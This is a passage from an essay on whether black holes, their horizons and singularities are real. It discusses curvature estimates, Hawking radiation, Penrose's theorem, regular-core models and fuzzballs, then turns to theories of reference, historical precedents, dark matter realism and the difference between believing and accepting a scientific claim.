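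r ≈ (1.02 × 10⁴ / 3.8 × 10⁶⁹)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻²² metres.

A black hole with the mass of the Sun has its horizon at a radius of 2,950 metres. A body that falls in from far away takes about 6.6 microseconds, by its own clock, to get from the horizon to r = 0, and it meets Planck-scale curvature only in the last 10⁻⁴³ seconds. For Sagittarius A*, curvature reaches that scale at a radius of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ metres.

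The conclusion holds even if the estimated scale is far off. If general relativity failed at a curvature of only 10¹² per square metre, which corresponds to a length of a thousandth of a millimetre, it would still fail only inside a radius of about two millimetres for a black hole of one solar mass. To fail at that black hole's horizon, the theory would have to fail at a length of about 1.6 kilometres. Black holes heavier than about seven Suns have less curvature at their horizons than a neutron star has at its surface, where physicists use general relativity without hesitation.

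Rotation enlarges the region where general relativity may fail. A rotating black hole in the Kerr solution has a second horizon inside the first, and calculations indicate that infalling radiation makes the curvature grow enormously at this inner horizon. For a black hole of one solar mass with 70 per cent of the maximum spin, the inner horizon is at a radius of about 420 metres and the outer one at about 2,530. General relativity may therefore fail hundreds of metres from the centre, rather than at 10⁻²² metres. But if the theory holds at the outer horizon, a failure inside it cannot affect anything outside.

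### Hawking radiation and the word "never"

Quantum effects can be weak and still matter if they have long enough to act. Hawking applied quantum theory to matter in Einstein's classical spacetime and found that a black hole glows like a warm body with the temperature

T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and k is Boltzmann's constant. For one solar mass this is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, or 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The black hole gives off about 10⁻²⁸ watts. Meanwhile it absorbs roughly two kilowatts from the microwave afterglow of the Big Bang, which has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. It is therefore growing, and it cannot begin to shrink until the universe is colder than it is, some 300 billion years from now if the expansion goes as expected.

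After that, the time to evaporate is

t = 5120πG²M³/(ħc⁴),

or about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years for one solar mass, more than 10⁵⁷ times the present age of the universe. For Sagittarius A* it is about 10⁸⁷ years. Nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, and with these figures nobody could expect to.

If everything that falls into a black hole eventually comes back out, claim 4 may be false of every real black hole while claim 3 stays true. Hawking's calculation should hold for almost the whole evaporation, because the curvature at the horizon stays far below the quantum-gravity scale until the black hole has shrunk to about 20 millionths of a gram. Physicists don't yet have the theory they would need to work out whether anything is left after that.

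### What Penrose assumed and proved

The singularity lies where general relativity is least reliable, yet Penrose derived it with a theorem. José Senovilla explains in *The influence of Penrose's singularity theorem in General Relativity* (2022) that Penrose proved five assumptions inconsistent. In plain terms, they are:

1. Spacetime is smooth and has a consistent direction of time.
2. Space at some instant is infinite, and its state then fixes the whole past and future.
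3. There is a closed trapped surface.
4. Gravity never makes neighbouring light rays spread apart. In general relativity, this holds if light never meets negative energy.
5. Every light ray can continue for ever into the future.

Physicists usually keep assumptions 1 to 4 for a collapsing star and conclude that some light ray ends.

Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out the proof. Let θ be the fractional rate at which a front of light grows in area. On a trapped surface it is negative for both the outgoing and the ingoing front. Assumption 4 then gives

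dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2,

where λ measures progress along a ray. A front that starts with θ = θ₀ shrinks faster and faster, and its neighbouring rays must meet before λ reaches 2/|θ₀|. After rays meet, they no longer run along the edge of the region that the trapped surface can influence. If every ray lasted long enough to meet its neighbours, this edge would therefore close up into something finite. But assumption 2 implies that a closed edge would have to match the whole of infinite space point for point, which nothing finite can do. So at least one ray must stop short.

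Edward Witten notes in *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019) that a trapped surface stays trapped if the geometry changes slightly, so a few bumps on the star cannot prevent Penrose's result that a light ray ends. Witten also says that the name "singularity theorem" rests on the presumption that the ray ends because the curvature becomes infinite, as it does in the Schwarzschild solution. Penrose did not prove this, or that an event horizon forms.

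### A failed theory or an edge of spacetime

Romero treats the ray's end as a defect of the theory, arguing that the theorem is about models of spacetime, not spacetime itself. On this view, a singularity is a way in which a model is incomplete, not an object. Romero is right that a theorem about a model cannot prove that anything exists. But that is also true of theorems about the Kerr exterior, which astronomers have tested with some success. And a model whose paths end is defective only if the real paths continue, and whether they do is in dispute.

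One argument against spacetime really having an edge, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that whatever made spacetime had no reason to stop if it could have made more. Those who accept that there may be an edge can reply that spacetime was not built up piece by piece and simply has the shape it has. Another objection is that a singularity has no location, since a path that ended at a point of spacetime could continue through it. But the encyclopedia points out that being Euclidean is a real property of a space, even though it has no precise location either.

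The curvature figures partly support those who blame the theory. At the horizon of a solar-mass black hole, the curvature is a factor of 10^76 below the quantum-gravity scale, and nobody has tested the theory near that scale. This is a good reason not to rely on general relativity's prediction of a singularity, but it is not evidence that there is none. Quantum theory undermines assumption 4 because it allows negative energy, which Hawking radiation depends on. However, in 2013 Aron Wall derived a singularity theorem that replaces this assumption with a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which many physicists expect to survive in quantum gravity.

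### Models without a singularity

Theorists have long known how to write down a black hole with a harmless centre. Sean Hayward proposed a simple one in 2006. In the Schwarzschild solution, the horizon is where the function 1 − R/r equals zero. Hayward replaced this function with

f(r) = 1 − Rr²/(r³ + Rℓ²),

where ℓ is a small length. Far from the centre this is almost exactly 1 − R/r. Near the centre it becomes 1 − r²/ℓ², which describes a small core of finite curvature. If ℓ is the Planck length and the mass is the Sun's, the outer horizon shifts inwards by ℓ²/R, or about 10⁻⁷³ metres. Removing the singularity makes no detectable difference outside.

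Hayward chose the function by hand. More recent models derive such functions by adding curvature terms, often an infinite series, to Einstein's equations. *Regular black holes from pure gravity*, which Pablo Bueno, Pablo Cano and Robie Hennigar posted in 2024, did this for spacetimes with five or more dimensions. *Regular black hole formation in four-dimensional non-polynomial gravities* (2025) describes how such black holes form in four dimensions, as in the real world.

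*Rational regular black holes in non-polynomial gravity* (2026) explains that a core of this kind requires an inner horizon, even in a black hole that doesn't rotate. Beyond an inner horizon, the earlier state of space no longer determines what happens, so assumption 2 fails and Penrose's theorem does not apply. But inner horizons are prone to "mass inflation", in which small disturbances build up until the curvature becomes enormous, so a model that removes one singularity this way may produce another.

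How fast this happens depends on the inner horizon's surface gravity, a measure of how strongly light bunches up there. The 2026 paper shows that the surface gravity falls to zero as the number of added terms goes to infinity. *Regular black holes without mass-inflation instability and gravastars from modified gravity* (2025) also addresses the problem. But the 2026 paper calls its result "very insufficient" because it covers only black holes without charge or rotation, and real black holes rotate. Nobody has yet shown that a realistic black hole has a stable core of this kind.

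### Firewalls and fuzzballs

The curvature argument depends on the assumption that general relativity fails only where curvature is high. Some physicists reject this assumption and expect large quantum effects at the horizon, even if the curvature there is low.

Ahmed Almheiri, Donald Marolf, Joseph Polchinski and James Sully gave one reason in 2012. If the horizon is as uneventful as general relativity predicts, each particle of Hawking radiation must be fully entangled with a partner inside, meaning that quantum theory ties their properties together. But if evaporation preserves information, each particle emitted after roughly the middle of the black hole's life must also be fully entangled with radiation that left earlier. Quantum theory doesn't allow a particle to be fully entangled with two separate things. They thought the most conservative solution was to give up the assumption that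 the horizon is uneventful. An infalling astronaut would then meet a "firewall" of high-energy particles and burn up.

One reply is that no known black hole is nearly old enough to have a firewall, since half the lifetime of a solar-mass black hole is about 10⁶⁷ years. This answers the original argument well, but in some versions the firewall forms much sooner. Another reply is that the partner inside and the early radiation are not two separate things. Calculations since 2019 by Geoffrey Penington and by Almheiri and others support this. They recover the pattern of entanglement needed to preserve information, and in them part of the interior is encoded in the radiation outside. Most of these calculations use simplified models of gravity, so the matter isn't settled. In any case, the firewall argument assumes ordinary physics outside the horizon, so a firewall would kill the astronaut without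 changing the orbit of S2.

Fuzzballs are a greater threat to the standard picture. Drawing on string theory, Samir Mathur and others propose that a black hole is a tangle of strings and higher-dimensional structures about as large as the horizon would be, with no horizon and no ordinary interior. Mathur argued in 2009 that small corrections to Hawking's calculation can never add up to preserve information, so the physics at the horizon must change completely.

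The heaviest black holes can form from matter no denser than water, so it is hard to see why a collapsing star would turn into a fuzzball. Mathur argues that the chance of the star turning into any one fuzzball state is tiny, about e^(−S), where S is the black hole's entropy, around 10⁷⁷ for one solar mass. But there are about e^S such states, so the total chance need not be small. If he is right, low curvature does not guarantee that the classical model holds, because the outcome depends on the number of available states.

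Critics reply that most of the fuzzballs constructed in detail correspond to special black holes that are highly charged and highly symmetric, unlike anything astronomers see. Nobody has constructed the fuzzball states of an ordinary uncharged, rotating black hole, or traced the collapse of a star into a fuzzball. The proposal is serious, but its application to the objects astronomers observe is still conjecture.

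If Mathur is right, claims 4 and 5 are false, and so is the part of claim 3 that denies a surface. Claim 1 would be unaffected, and light could still stay inside for longer than anyone could observe, because a fuzzball is supposed to release what it absorbs no faster than Hawking radiation would.

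## When a fault in the model is a reason to doubt the object

If Mathur is right about fuzzballs, physicists could say either that black holes turned out to have no horizons, or that there are no black holes and Sagittarius A*, the object at the centre of the Milky Way, is something else. Both statements describe the same object and differ only over what the term "black hole" refers to. Whether the object exists is a separate question, which depends on whether the evidence for it relied on the part of the model that failed.

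### What "black hole" refers to

On a descriptive account of reference, a scientific term refers to whatever fits the description that a theory attaches to it. If the description of a black hole includes an exact event horizon and nothing has one, "black hole" refers to nothing. Narayan defines black holes by mass and compactness, so under that definition many objects would still be black holes even if none had an exact event horizon.

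Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a causal account of reference in the 1970s. Someone points to a sample, or to some effects, and names whatever is there or whatever produces the effects. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and it keeps referring to the same thing even if everyone's beliefs about that thing change. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* gives the example of a speaker who names gold by pointing to a piece of yellow metal. The speaker would still have been talking about gold if gold had turned out to be green. On this account, "black hole" refers to whatever holds the star S2 in its orbit and produces the other effects astronomers attribute to black holes. If those objects have no exact event horizons, then black holes have none, and physicists held a false belief about them.

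The history of the term "black hole" fits neither account neatly. Eckart, Hüttemann and colleagues (2017) report in *The Milky Way's Supermassive Black Hole* that physicists were using it at meetings by 1963 and that John Wheeler proposed it as a technical term in 1967, shortly before astronomers found the first stellar candidates. It began as a label for something in the equations, whereas "Sagittarius A*" names a radio source that Bruce Balick and Robert Brown discovered in 1974. That name would still refer to the source whatever we learned about horizons. Rovelli treats "black hole" the same way, using it for the objects astronomers see.

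Both accounts have well-known defects. On the descriptive account, a term can too easily fail to refer. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, yet hardly anyone concludes that he was talking about nothing. The causal account has the opposite problem. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that they thought caused burning. If the word meant whatever causes burning, it would refer to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. Similarly, if Masi's balls of dark matter produced the effects astronomers see, they would count as black holes despite having surfaces. Eckart and colleagues make the related argument that dismissing the event horizon as an artefact of classical theory makes it even harder to tell a black hole from another compact object of the same mass.

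Putnam proposed forgiving a false description if the speaker would have accepted a reasonable correction, as Bohr did. Hao objects that Putnam gives no test of what is reasonable. The philosopher Stathis Psillos proposed a hybrid, in which a term refers to whatever produces the effects in the way the theory describes. This raises the question of how much of the description has to be true.

Rivat (2025) argues in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* that only the part of a description within the theory's range of proven accuracy helps fix what a term refers to. The way metal foils scattered charged particles showed Ernest Rutherford that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre, the nucleus. His model also treated the nucleus as a point, but the experiments could not probe such short distances, so Rivat gives that detail no role in fixing what "nucleus" refers to.

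The singularity is in much the same position as Rutherford's point. Astronomers have tested general relativity outside the objects they call black holes, so on Rivat's account the description that fixes the reference would cover mass, compactness and the curvature outside. It would leave out the singularity, and also the exact event horizon, because locating that horizon would require observing for an infinite time. *Black holes reconsidered* (2011) offers a useful replacement, the "stand-in horizon", the surface where the event horizon would lie if the incomplete model were valid.

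The hybrid account matches how physicists talk about electrons and nuclei, and it is probably the best of the three for black holes. But it only settles which word to use, because someone who prefers the strict description and says that Sagittarius A* is not a black hole still has to explain what S2 is orbiting.

### Objects that outlived their models

In 1897 J. J. Thomson measured how electric and magnetic fields bend cathode rays, the beams that cross an evacuated glass tube. The rays behaved like streams of negatively charged particles whose mass-to-charge ratio was, by Hao's figure, about 1,400 times smaller than a hydrogen atom's (the modern figure is about 1,840). Thomson later pictured atoms as balls of positive charge with electrons embedded in them. Rutherford replaced that model in 1911 with an atom that had a nucleus, Bohr then put the electrons on definite orbits, and quantum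 mechanics did away with the orbits in the 1920s. Physicists continued to accept electrons through these changes because the bending of the rays had never depended on how electrons are arranged in atoms.

Atoms have a similar history. Around 1900, some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, still doubted that atoms existed. Jean Perrin then calculated the number of molecules in a standard quantity of matter from several unrelated effects, including the jiggling of tiny grains in water, and got roughly the same answer each time. None of his methods required a correct picture of the inside of an atom.

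Chemists once thought that burning bodies released a substance called phlogiston, but metals gain weight when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier showed in the 1770s that they take something from the air. Chemists abandoned phlogiston because the term had nothing to refer to once they rejected the idea that a substance leaves the burning body. Yet the same theory led to a discovery. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that supported burning and breathing far better than ordinary air. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed it contained no phlogiston and so could absorb more of it than ordinary air could. Hao argues that Priestley was nevertheless referring to oxygen, because the gas was in the jar and anyone who follows the same procedure today gets oxygen.

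Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a material called the ether carried light. Experiments on interference had shown that light behaves as a wave, and physicists assumed that every wave needs a medium, as sound needs air. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether. They expected their interference pattern to shift by 0.4 of the distance between its fringes, and found less than a twentieth of that shift. Einstein's 1905 theory did without the ether. The evidence that light behaves as a wave was as good as before, but physicists had inferred the ether from it by assuming that every wave needs a medium, and that assumption failed.

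Astronomers once inferred a planet, Vulcan, from Newton's theory. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier then noticed that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and in 1859 he proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra turning, 43 arcseconds a century, from general relativity without an additional planet.

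Vulcan is the most worrying precedent for black holes, because astronomers also infer the mass of Sagittarius A* from an orbit. But the case for Vulcan required the theory of gravity to be far more accurate. Mercury travels round the Sun about 415 times a century, so the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century is about 8 parts in 100 million of the angle it covers. An error that small in Newton's theory was enough to explain Mercury's orbit without Vulcan, whereas explaining S2's orbit without a central mass in the Milky Way would require the theory to be wrong about almost the entire pull on the star.

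### The realist answer and past failures

Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful theories accurately describe the world, including the parts nobody can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, most people define it by whether theories are at least approximately true, and some by whether their terms refer to real things. A common argument for realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

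Larry Laudan attacked this argument in 1981 with examples of successful theories whose central terms, such as "phlogiston" and "ether", refer to nothing by later standards. If success did not guarantee reference then, it may not do so now. Philip Kitcher, Psillos and other realists reply that these theories succeeded because parts of them were true, and that later theories kept those parts. For example, light obeys wave equations even though no ether carries it.

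Kyle Stanford objects that this reply depends on hindsight. Realists identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success by looking at which parts survived, and they can't do this for a theory that has not yet failed. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations for light physicists still use, thought there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets, an idea physicists later abandoned. Stanford also argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, and that today's scientists may be failing in the same way.

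Rivat tries to meet the objection about hindsight with a test that scientists can apply before a theory fails. The idea is to write a law as the first term in a series of possible corrections. For a body at distance r from a mass M, Newton's law becomes

d²r/dt² = −(GM/r²)(1 + b₁r₀/r + b₂r₀²/r² + …),

where r₀ is the distance at which the law breaks down and the unknown numbers b₁, b₂ and so on are of order one. Rivat mentions the Schwarzschild radius as a possible value of r₀. At S2's closest approach, about 1,400 Schwarzschild radii, the first correction to the pull on it is only about 0.07 per cent. An astronomer could therefore expect the mass to survive the replacement of Newton's theory, even without knowing what would replace it.

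For Mercury, the first correction is about 5 parts in 100 million, close to the size of the effect that Le Verrier attributed to unseen matter. So the anomaly taken as evidence for Vulcan was no larger than the error the series allows. This comparison relies partly on hindsight, because astronomers in 1859 had no reason to choose that value of r₀. The series also covers only corrections that shrink with distance and respect the law's basic principles. It doesn't account for alternatives that break those rules, so Stanford's worry about theories nobody has thought of is still partly justified.

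### The dependence test

The historical cases suggest a test. Suppose that physicists come to doubt an assumption in a model. They can write out the steps that lead from the data to a claim about the object, remove every step that needs the assumption, and see how well the data still support the claim. They should also ask what would probably take the assumption's place, since the replacement may have consequences of its own. In terms of probability, the doubt D counts against the claim C only if

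P(C given D) < P(C).

Thomson's model of the atom was wrong, but that is no reason to doubt the electron, because no step in the cathode-ray measurement used the model. The case for the ether did depend on the rule that waves need a medium, so it fails without that rule. But Maxwell would not have listed the rule as doubtful, so the test would not have helped him, because it only shows what follows from a doubt somebody already has.

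Some invented probabilities show how the test works for the five claims. Take a dark object of five solar masses in orbit with an ordinary star, and let each claim include the ones before it. The probability of all five is then a product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4).

Suppose a physicist begins with 0.999 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.28. The table shows how three discoveries would affect each claim.

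| Claim, with those before it | At the start | A finite core replaces the singularity | Trapped light eventually gets out | General relativity fails inside neutron stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dark, compact mass | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2. Kerr outside | 97% | 97% | 97% | 50% |
| 3. No surface, light trapped | 94% | 94% | 94% | 30% |
| 4. Exact event horizon | 47% | 47% | 4.7% | 15% |
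| 5. Singularity | 28% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9% |

In the column for the finite core, only the last factor changes, from 0.6 to 0.02. This makes claim 5 very improbable and leaves the probabilities of the other four claims unchanged. A scientist can consistently be 99.9 per cent sure of claim 1 and 99.1 per cent sure that claim 5 is false. The rules of probability require only that the five claims together are no more probable than claim 1 alone.

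In the next column, physicists learn that quantum effects remove the singularity and also release the trapped light at the very end. The fourth factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the fifth from 0.6 to 0.2. Claim 5 is exactly as probable as it was with the finite core, but claim 4 is ten times less probable. The effect on the other claims therefore depends on why physicists doubt the singularity, not on how strongly they doubt it.

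The last column involves the maximum mass of a neutron star. A star holds itself up because its pressure P increases towards the centre. In Newton's theory, the balance between pressure and gravity requires

dP/dr = −Gmρ/r²,

where ρ is the density at radius r and m is the mass inside that radius. Robert Oppenheimer and George Volkoff used the version from general relativity in 1939:

dP/dr = −G(ρ + P/c²)(m + 4πr³P/c²) / [r²(1 − 2Gm/c²r)].

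All three changes make gravity stronger. Pressure now appears on the right-hand side, so the pressure that holds the star up also strengthens the gravity pulling it in. Above the limit of about three times the Sun's mass, no pressure can hold the star up.

Astronomers use this limit to argue that a dark object of five solar masses cannot be a neutron star and so probably has no surface. If gravity inside neutron stars were weaker than general relativity predicts, the object might be an unusually heavy neutron star, and claim 3 would lose much of its support. Claim 2 would also lose support, because physicists could no longer rely on the Kerr solution at the horizon of a five-solar-mass black hole, where the curvature is about twice that at the surface of a typical neutron star. In the table, P(2 given 1) falls to 0.5 and P(3 given 1–2) to 0.6. Claim 5 is then ten times more probable than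 in the other two cases, even though claim 3 has lost two-thirds of its probability.

Claim 1 is still safe, because the companion star's orbit gives the mass without any theory of neutron stars. The case that Sagittarius A* is a black hole would hardly be affected. At the density of a neutron star, its 4.3 million solar masses would fit in a ball about 1,700 kilometres in radius, far inside the Schwarzschild radius of 12.7 million kilometres. A stronger kind of neutron star could not explain it unless general relativity also failed at the horizon, where the curvature is about 400 billion times lower than at a neutron star's surface.

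Doubts about claim 1 usually come from ordinary astronomy. In 2020 Thomas Rivinius and colleagues reported a black hole of at least 4.2 solar masses in the star system HR 6819. They calculated its mass from the motion of a visible star, which they took to be a normal giant of several solar masses. In 2022 Abigail Frost and colleagues, including Rivinius, found that this star was orbiting a second visible star, to which it had lost much of its mass. The case for the black hole had depended on the earlier model of the first star, so when that model failed, there was no longer any reason to believe the black hole existed.

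### Dark matter

Dark matter is a harder case. In the standard model of cosmology, it makes up about 27 per cent of the universe's mass and energy, and ordinary matter about 5 per cent. The matter astronomers can see has too little gravity to explain how fast the outer parts of galaxies rotate or how much clusters of galaxies bend light. Either there is a great deal of unseen matter or gravity works differently under these conditions. A minority of physicists prefer the second explanation.

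Martens (2022), in *Dark Matter Realism*, argues that it is too early to be a realist about dark matter. Martens accepts that something is missing from the combination of visible matter and Einstein's gravity, but objects that the term "dark matter" specifies very little about what it is. A person could clearly believe in a fully specified candidate, such as a particular kind of particle with a mass of 2.8 trillion electronvolts. But the evidence does not single one out, and the masses of the viable candidates range over 90 orders of magnitude.

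The mainstream candidates for dark matter have little in common beyond being a massive field that makes up 27 per cent of the universe's mass and energy and has certain gravitational effects. If less popular proposals are included, the candidates share only that they contribute that 27 per cent or act as if they did. Even a change in the law of gravity would fit that description. Martens calls the concept "so vacuous, that it barely means anything at all".

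Martens compares dark matter with the early concept of the gene. In the 1860s Gregor Mendel explained patterns of inheritance in plants by "factors" that pass from one generation to the next. He could not say what they were made of, where they were or how they worked. As late as 1933 Thomas Morgan, whose group had found evidence that genes lie on chromosomes, said that genes might still be fictions. For Martens, realism about Mendel's factors would have been premature in the 1860s, whatever biologists found later. Martens also considers realism about dark matter premature, but that verdict could change as soon as there is more evidence about what dark matter is. When Martens wrote, all the evidence for it was gravitational, and experiments had not detected a particle. *Dark Matter* (2024) attributes physicists' use of arguments from explanatory power to this failure to detect a particle.

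In another paper, *Dark Matter Realism*, Allzén (2025) examines a reply by the philosopher Vaynberg, who uses Psillos's hybrid account. Vaynberg takes "dark matter" to name whatever is not made of protons and neutrons, has no electric charge, exerts gravity and flows like a fluid whose particles do not collide. He counts the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters of galaxies have passed through each other, as a detection of dark matter. The clusters' gas collided and lagged behind, while most of the mass, which astronomers mapped by the bending of light, kept going.

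Allzén objects that much of this description only lists properties that dark matter lacks. This is like defining oxygen as atoms that do not have one proton, which is true of every element except hydrogen. The description also excludes some candidates still under consideration, such as dark matter particles that collide with one another. Allzén does not conclude that dark matter is unreal, and allows that someone convinced that it exists could fault the traditional theory of realism instead.

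Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl think black holes are in a better position than dark matter. They cite the consistent estimates of black hole masses and the existence of two standard models, Schwarzschild and Kerr, whereas dark matter might be anything from new particles to black holes left over from the early universe. Their point about masses is weaker than it looks, because it compares the mass of a whole black hole with that of a single dark matter particle. Cosmologists agree fairly well on the total amount of dark matter, and physicists disagree about the inside of a black hole much as they disagree about what dark matter consists of.

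The dependence test gives a better contrast between Sagittarius A* and dark matter. On average, the star S2 accelerates towards Sagittarius A* at about 0.02 metres per second squared, four times the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. Astronomers have tested gravity thoroughly in that range. In the outskirts of galaxies, accelerations are around 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, about 200 million times smaller. Modified Newtonian Dynamics, the best-known alternative to dark matter, changes the law of gravity only at these tiny accelerations. If it is right, most of the evidence for dark matter from galaxies disappears, but the mass calculated for Sagittarius A* stays the same.

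Most cosmologists still prefer dark matter to modified gravity, partly because modified gravity has trouble explaining clusters such as the Bullet Cluster. But someone can consistently be certain of claim 1 and undecided about dark matter. Martens demands to know what the realist believes in, and under claim 1 the answer is a dark, compact mass at a known place.

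## Accepting a claim, believing it and using it as a working hypothesis

The dependence test shows which claims a doubt affects, but not what a scientist may do with a claim that remains doubtful. Astronomers regularly calculate with the Kerr solution, although many physicists do not believe in the singularity it contains. This is honest and consistent, because scientists can rely on a claim without believing it.

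### Belief, confidence and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in 1992, and Dellsén adopts his definitions in *Reconstructed Empiricism*. To believe a claim is to be disposed to feel it is true when the question comes up, whether or not one is willing to act on it. To accept a claim is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer who thinks a client is guilty can still accept the client's innocence for the trial. The lawyer can decide to adopt that policy, but would find it much harder, perhaps impossible, to decide to feel that the client is innocent.

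Acceptance can be partial. Dellsén gives the example of someone who takes Newtonian mechanics as given in basic calculations but not when working out a star's parallax, its apparent shift as the Earth orbits the Sun.

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers usually express as probabilities. But a list of probabilities leaves out much of what scientists do. *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003) points out that they favour certain theories in their lectures and textbooks, and build research projects on them.

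Whether it makes sense to rely on a claim depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, borrow an example from the philosopher Keith Frankish. A man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Somebody offers him a small sum to aim it at a person he loves and pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse to rely on his belief. Suppose that relying on a claim gains B if the claim is true and costs C if it is false, while not relying on it gains and costs nothing. With confidence p, relying on it pays on average only if

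pB > (1 − p)C, which gives p > C/(B + C).

If B is 100 dollars and the man values the life at 10 million dollars, he would need to be more than 99.999 per cent sure. He would need far less confidence in the same belief to rely on it when deciding whether to buy ammunition.

### Endorsement and pursuit

Researchers sometimes argue for theories they do not believe. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn off predators, and she agrees that this is more likely. But few people are working on the idea that the moths use their colours to signal to one another, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true.

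Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. Within a particular field, someone who endorses a theory is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans research around it and sticks with it despite contrary evidence. They must not know that the theory is false, and they must aim to help the field's inquiry. That aim can make it rational to endorse an improbable theory, because a field would explore the alternatives badly if everybody worked on the most likely idea. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics is not endorsing it, because the engineer knows it is not exactly true.

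In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which means judging it worth developing further. *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* (2017) builds on this distinction but defines acceptance more narrowly than Cohen does. Under its definition, a community accepts a theory when it takes the theory to be the best available description of its subject. In that sense physicists accept general relativity but only pursue string theory. People can also use a theory without accepting it. Around 1400, the accepted picture of the heavens gave each planet one epicycle, a small circle carried round by a larger one, but astronomers calculated planetary positions using several for each planet.

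Pursuit asks for less than endorsement. A physicist can spend a year on an idea without ever arguing that it is right.

### Chamberlin and the working hypothesis

A working hypothesis is a claim that scientists accept to guide their research, knowing that certain kinds of evidence would lead them to revise it. The best-known discussion of the term is *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin gave in October 1889 and published in *Science* in February 1890. Chamberlin reports that people already called the working hypothesis the scientific method of the day, and he disagrees with them.

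Chamberlin worried most about what he called a ruling theory. An investigator explains something too soon, grows as fond of the explanation as a parent of a child, and from then on notices mainly the facts that fit. A working hypothesis is supposed to be a tool for finding facts, including unwelcome ones. Chamberlin thought it a marked improvement on a ruling theory but warned that it could very easily become one. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at once, so that the investigator would have no favourite. He thought, for example, that rivers, glaciers and the sagging of the Earth's crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, and a geologist with only one of these hypotheses would probably not have looked for the other causes.

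Chamberlin admitted that his method has a drawback. Someone who responds to every small piece of evidence may keep changing course, and following a poorer policy consistently can work better than wavering between good ones. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) connect his method with a current debate in statistics over whether to test a single null hypothesis or use model selection, which compares several models on the same data.

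A person who calls a claim a working hypothesis concedes that it may be wrong, but may still believe it and have good evidence for it. The term can apply to a guess made on the first day of a project or a claim supported by a century of evidence. Calling a claim a working hypothesis does not by itself make it more credible, however. Chamberlin wrote that "no amount of provisional holding of a theory" justifies a final conviction if the investigation has been narrow.

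### Van Fraassen on observable things

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that a scientist can accept an entire theory while believing only part of it. He calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things is true, including things that nobody has observed yet. According to constructive empiricism, the position he introduced in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it. A scientist who accepts a theory uses it to design experiments and expects new theories to be compatible with it, but need not believe what it says about unobservable things. A scientific realist, as van Fraassen defines the term, holds that accepting a theory involves believing that it is true.

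Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, uses light as an example. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box through which a strong beam passes without lighting up anything inside. A person who looks in sees only black until a lever moves an object into the beam and the object shines. People see lit objects but not light itself. Somebody could therefore believe everything that a theory of light implies about which objects look bright and remain undecided about whether light is a real thing. More generally, a person who realises that one claim could be true without another can believe the first without believing the second.

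That makes the restricted belief possible. Van Fraassen argues that it is also reasonable, because many reasons for adopting a theory are not reasons to think it true. A theory may be simple, or unify facts that used to look unrelated. These features make it attractive for research, but in his view they don't make it more likely to be true, just as the comfort of believing in angels doesn't make angels more likely to exist.

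Van Fraassen denies that anyone can be obliged to believe more than the evidence contains. Siméon Poisson was convinced that light consists of particles and designed an experiment to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory. The result supported Fresnel. Van Fraassen does not think Poisson's earlier belief was irrational, but says that staying undecided would not have been irrational either.

Van Fraassen does not generally count using an instrument as observing. He compares the images from microscopes and radio telescopes to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everybody can see a rainbow and cameras record it, yet there is no coloured arch in the sky. A person can check a tree's reflection in water by looking at the tree, but nobody can check an electron microscope's image this way, so anyone who takes it for a picture of something real is adding an assumption. By the same reasoning,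 an astronomer could expect radio images of Sagittarius A* to keep showing a bright ring and remain undecided about what is inside it.

Critics ask why it should be harder to confirm that there are atoms than that there is some deep-sea animal nobody has seen yet. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) traces van Fraassen's view to scepticism about learning from experience, and gives the example of migratory birds, which can sense the Earth's magnetic field. Van Fraassen would let people believe in the field if they had that sense, but they may not believe in it from compass readings, even though those readings map the field in detail. This is a serious objection. Van Fraassen can fairly reply that a distinction may be vague and still real, but that does not explain why eyesight should matter so much.

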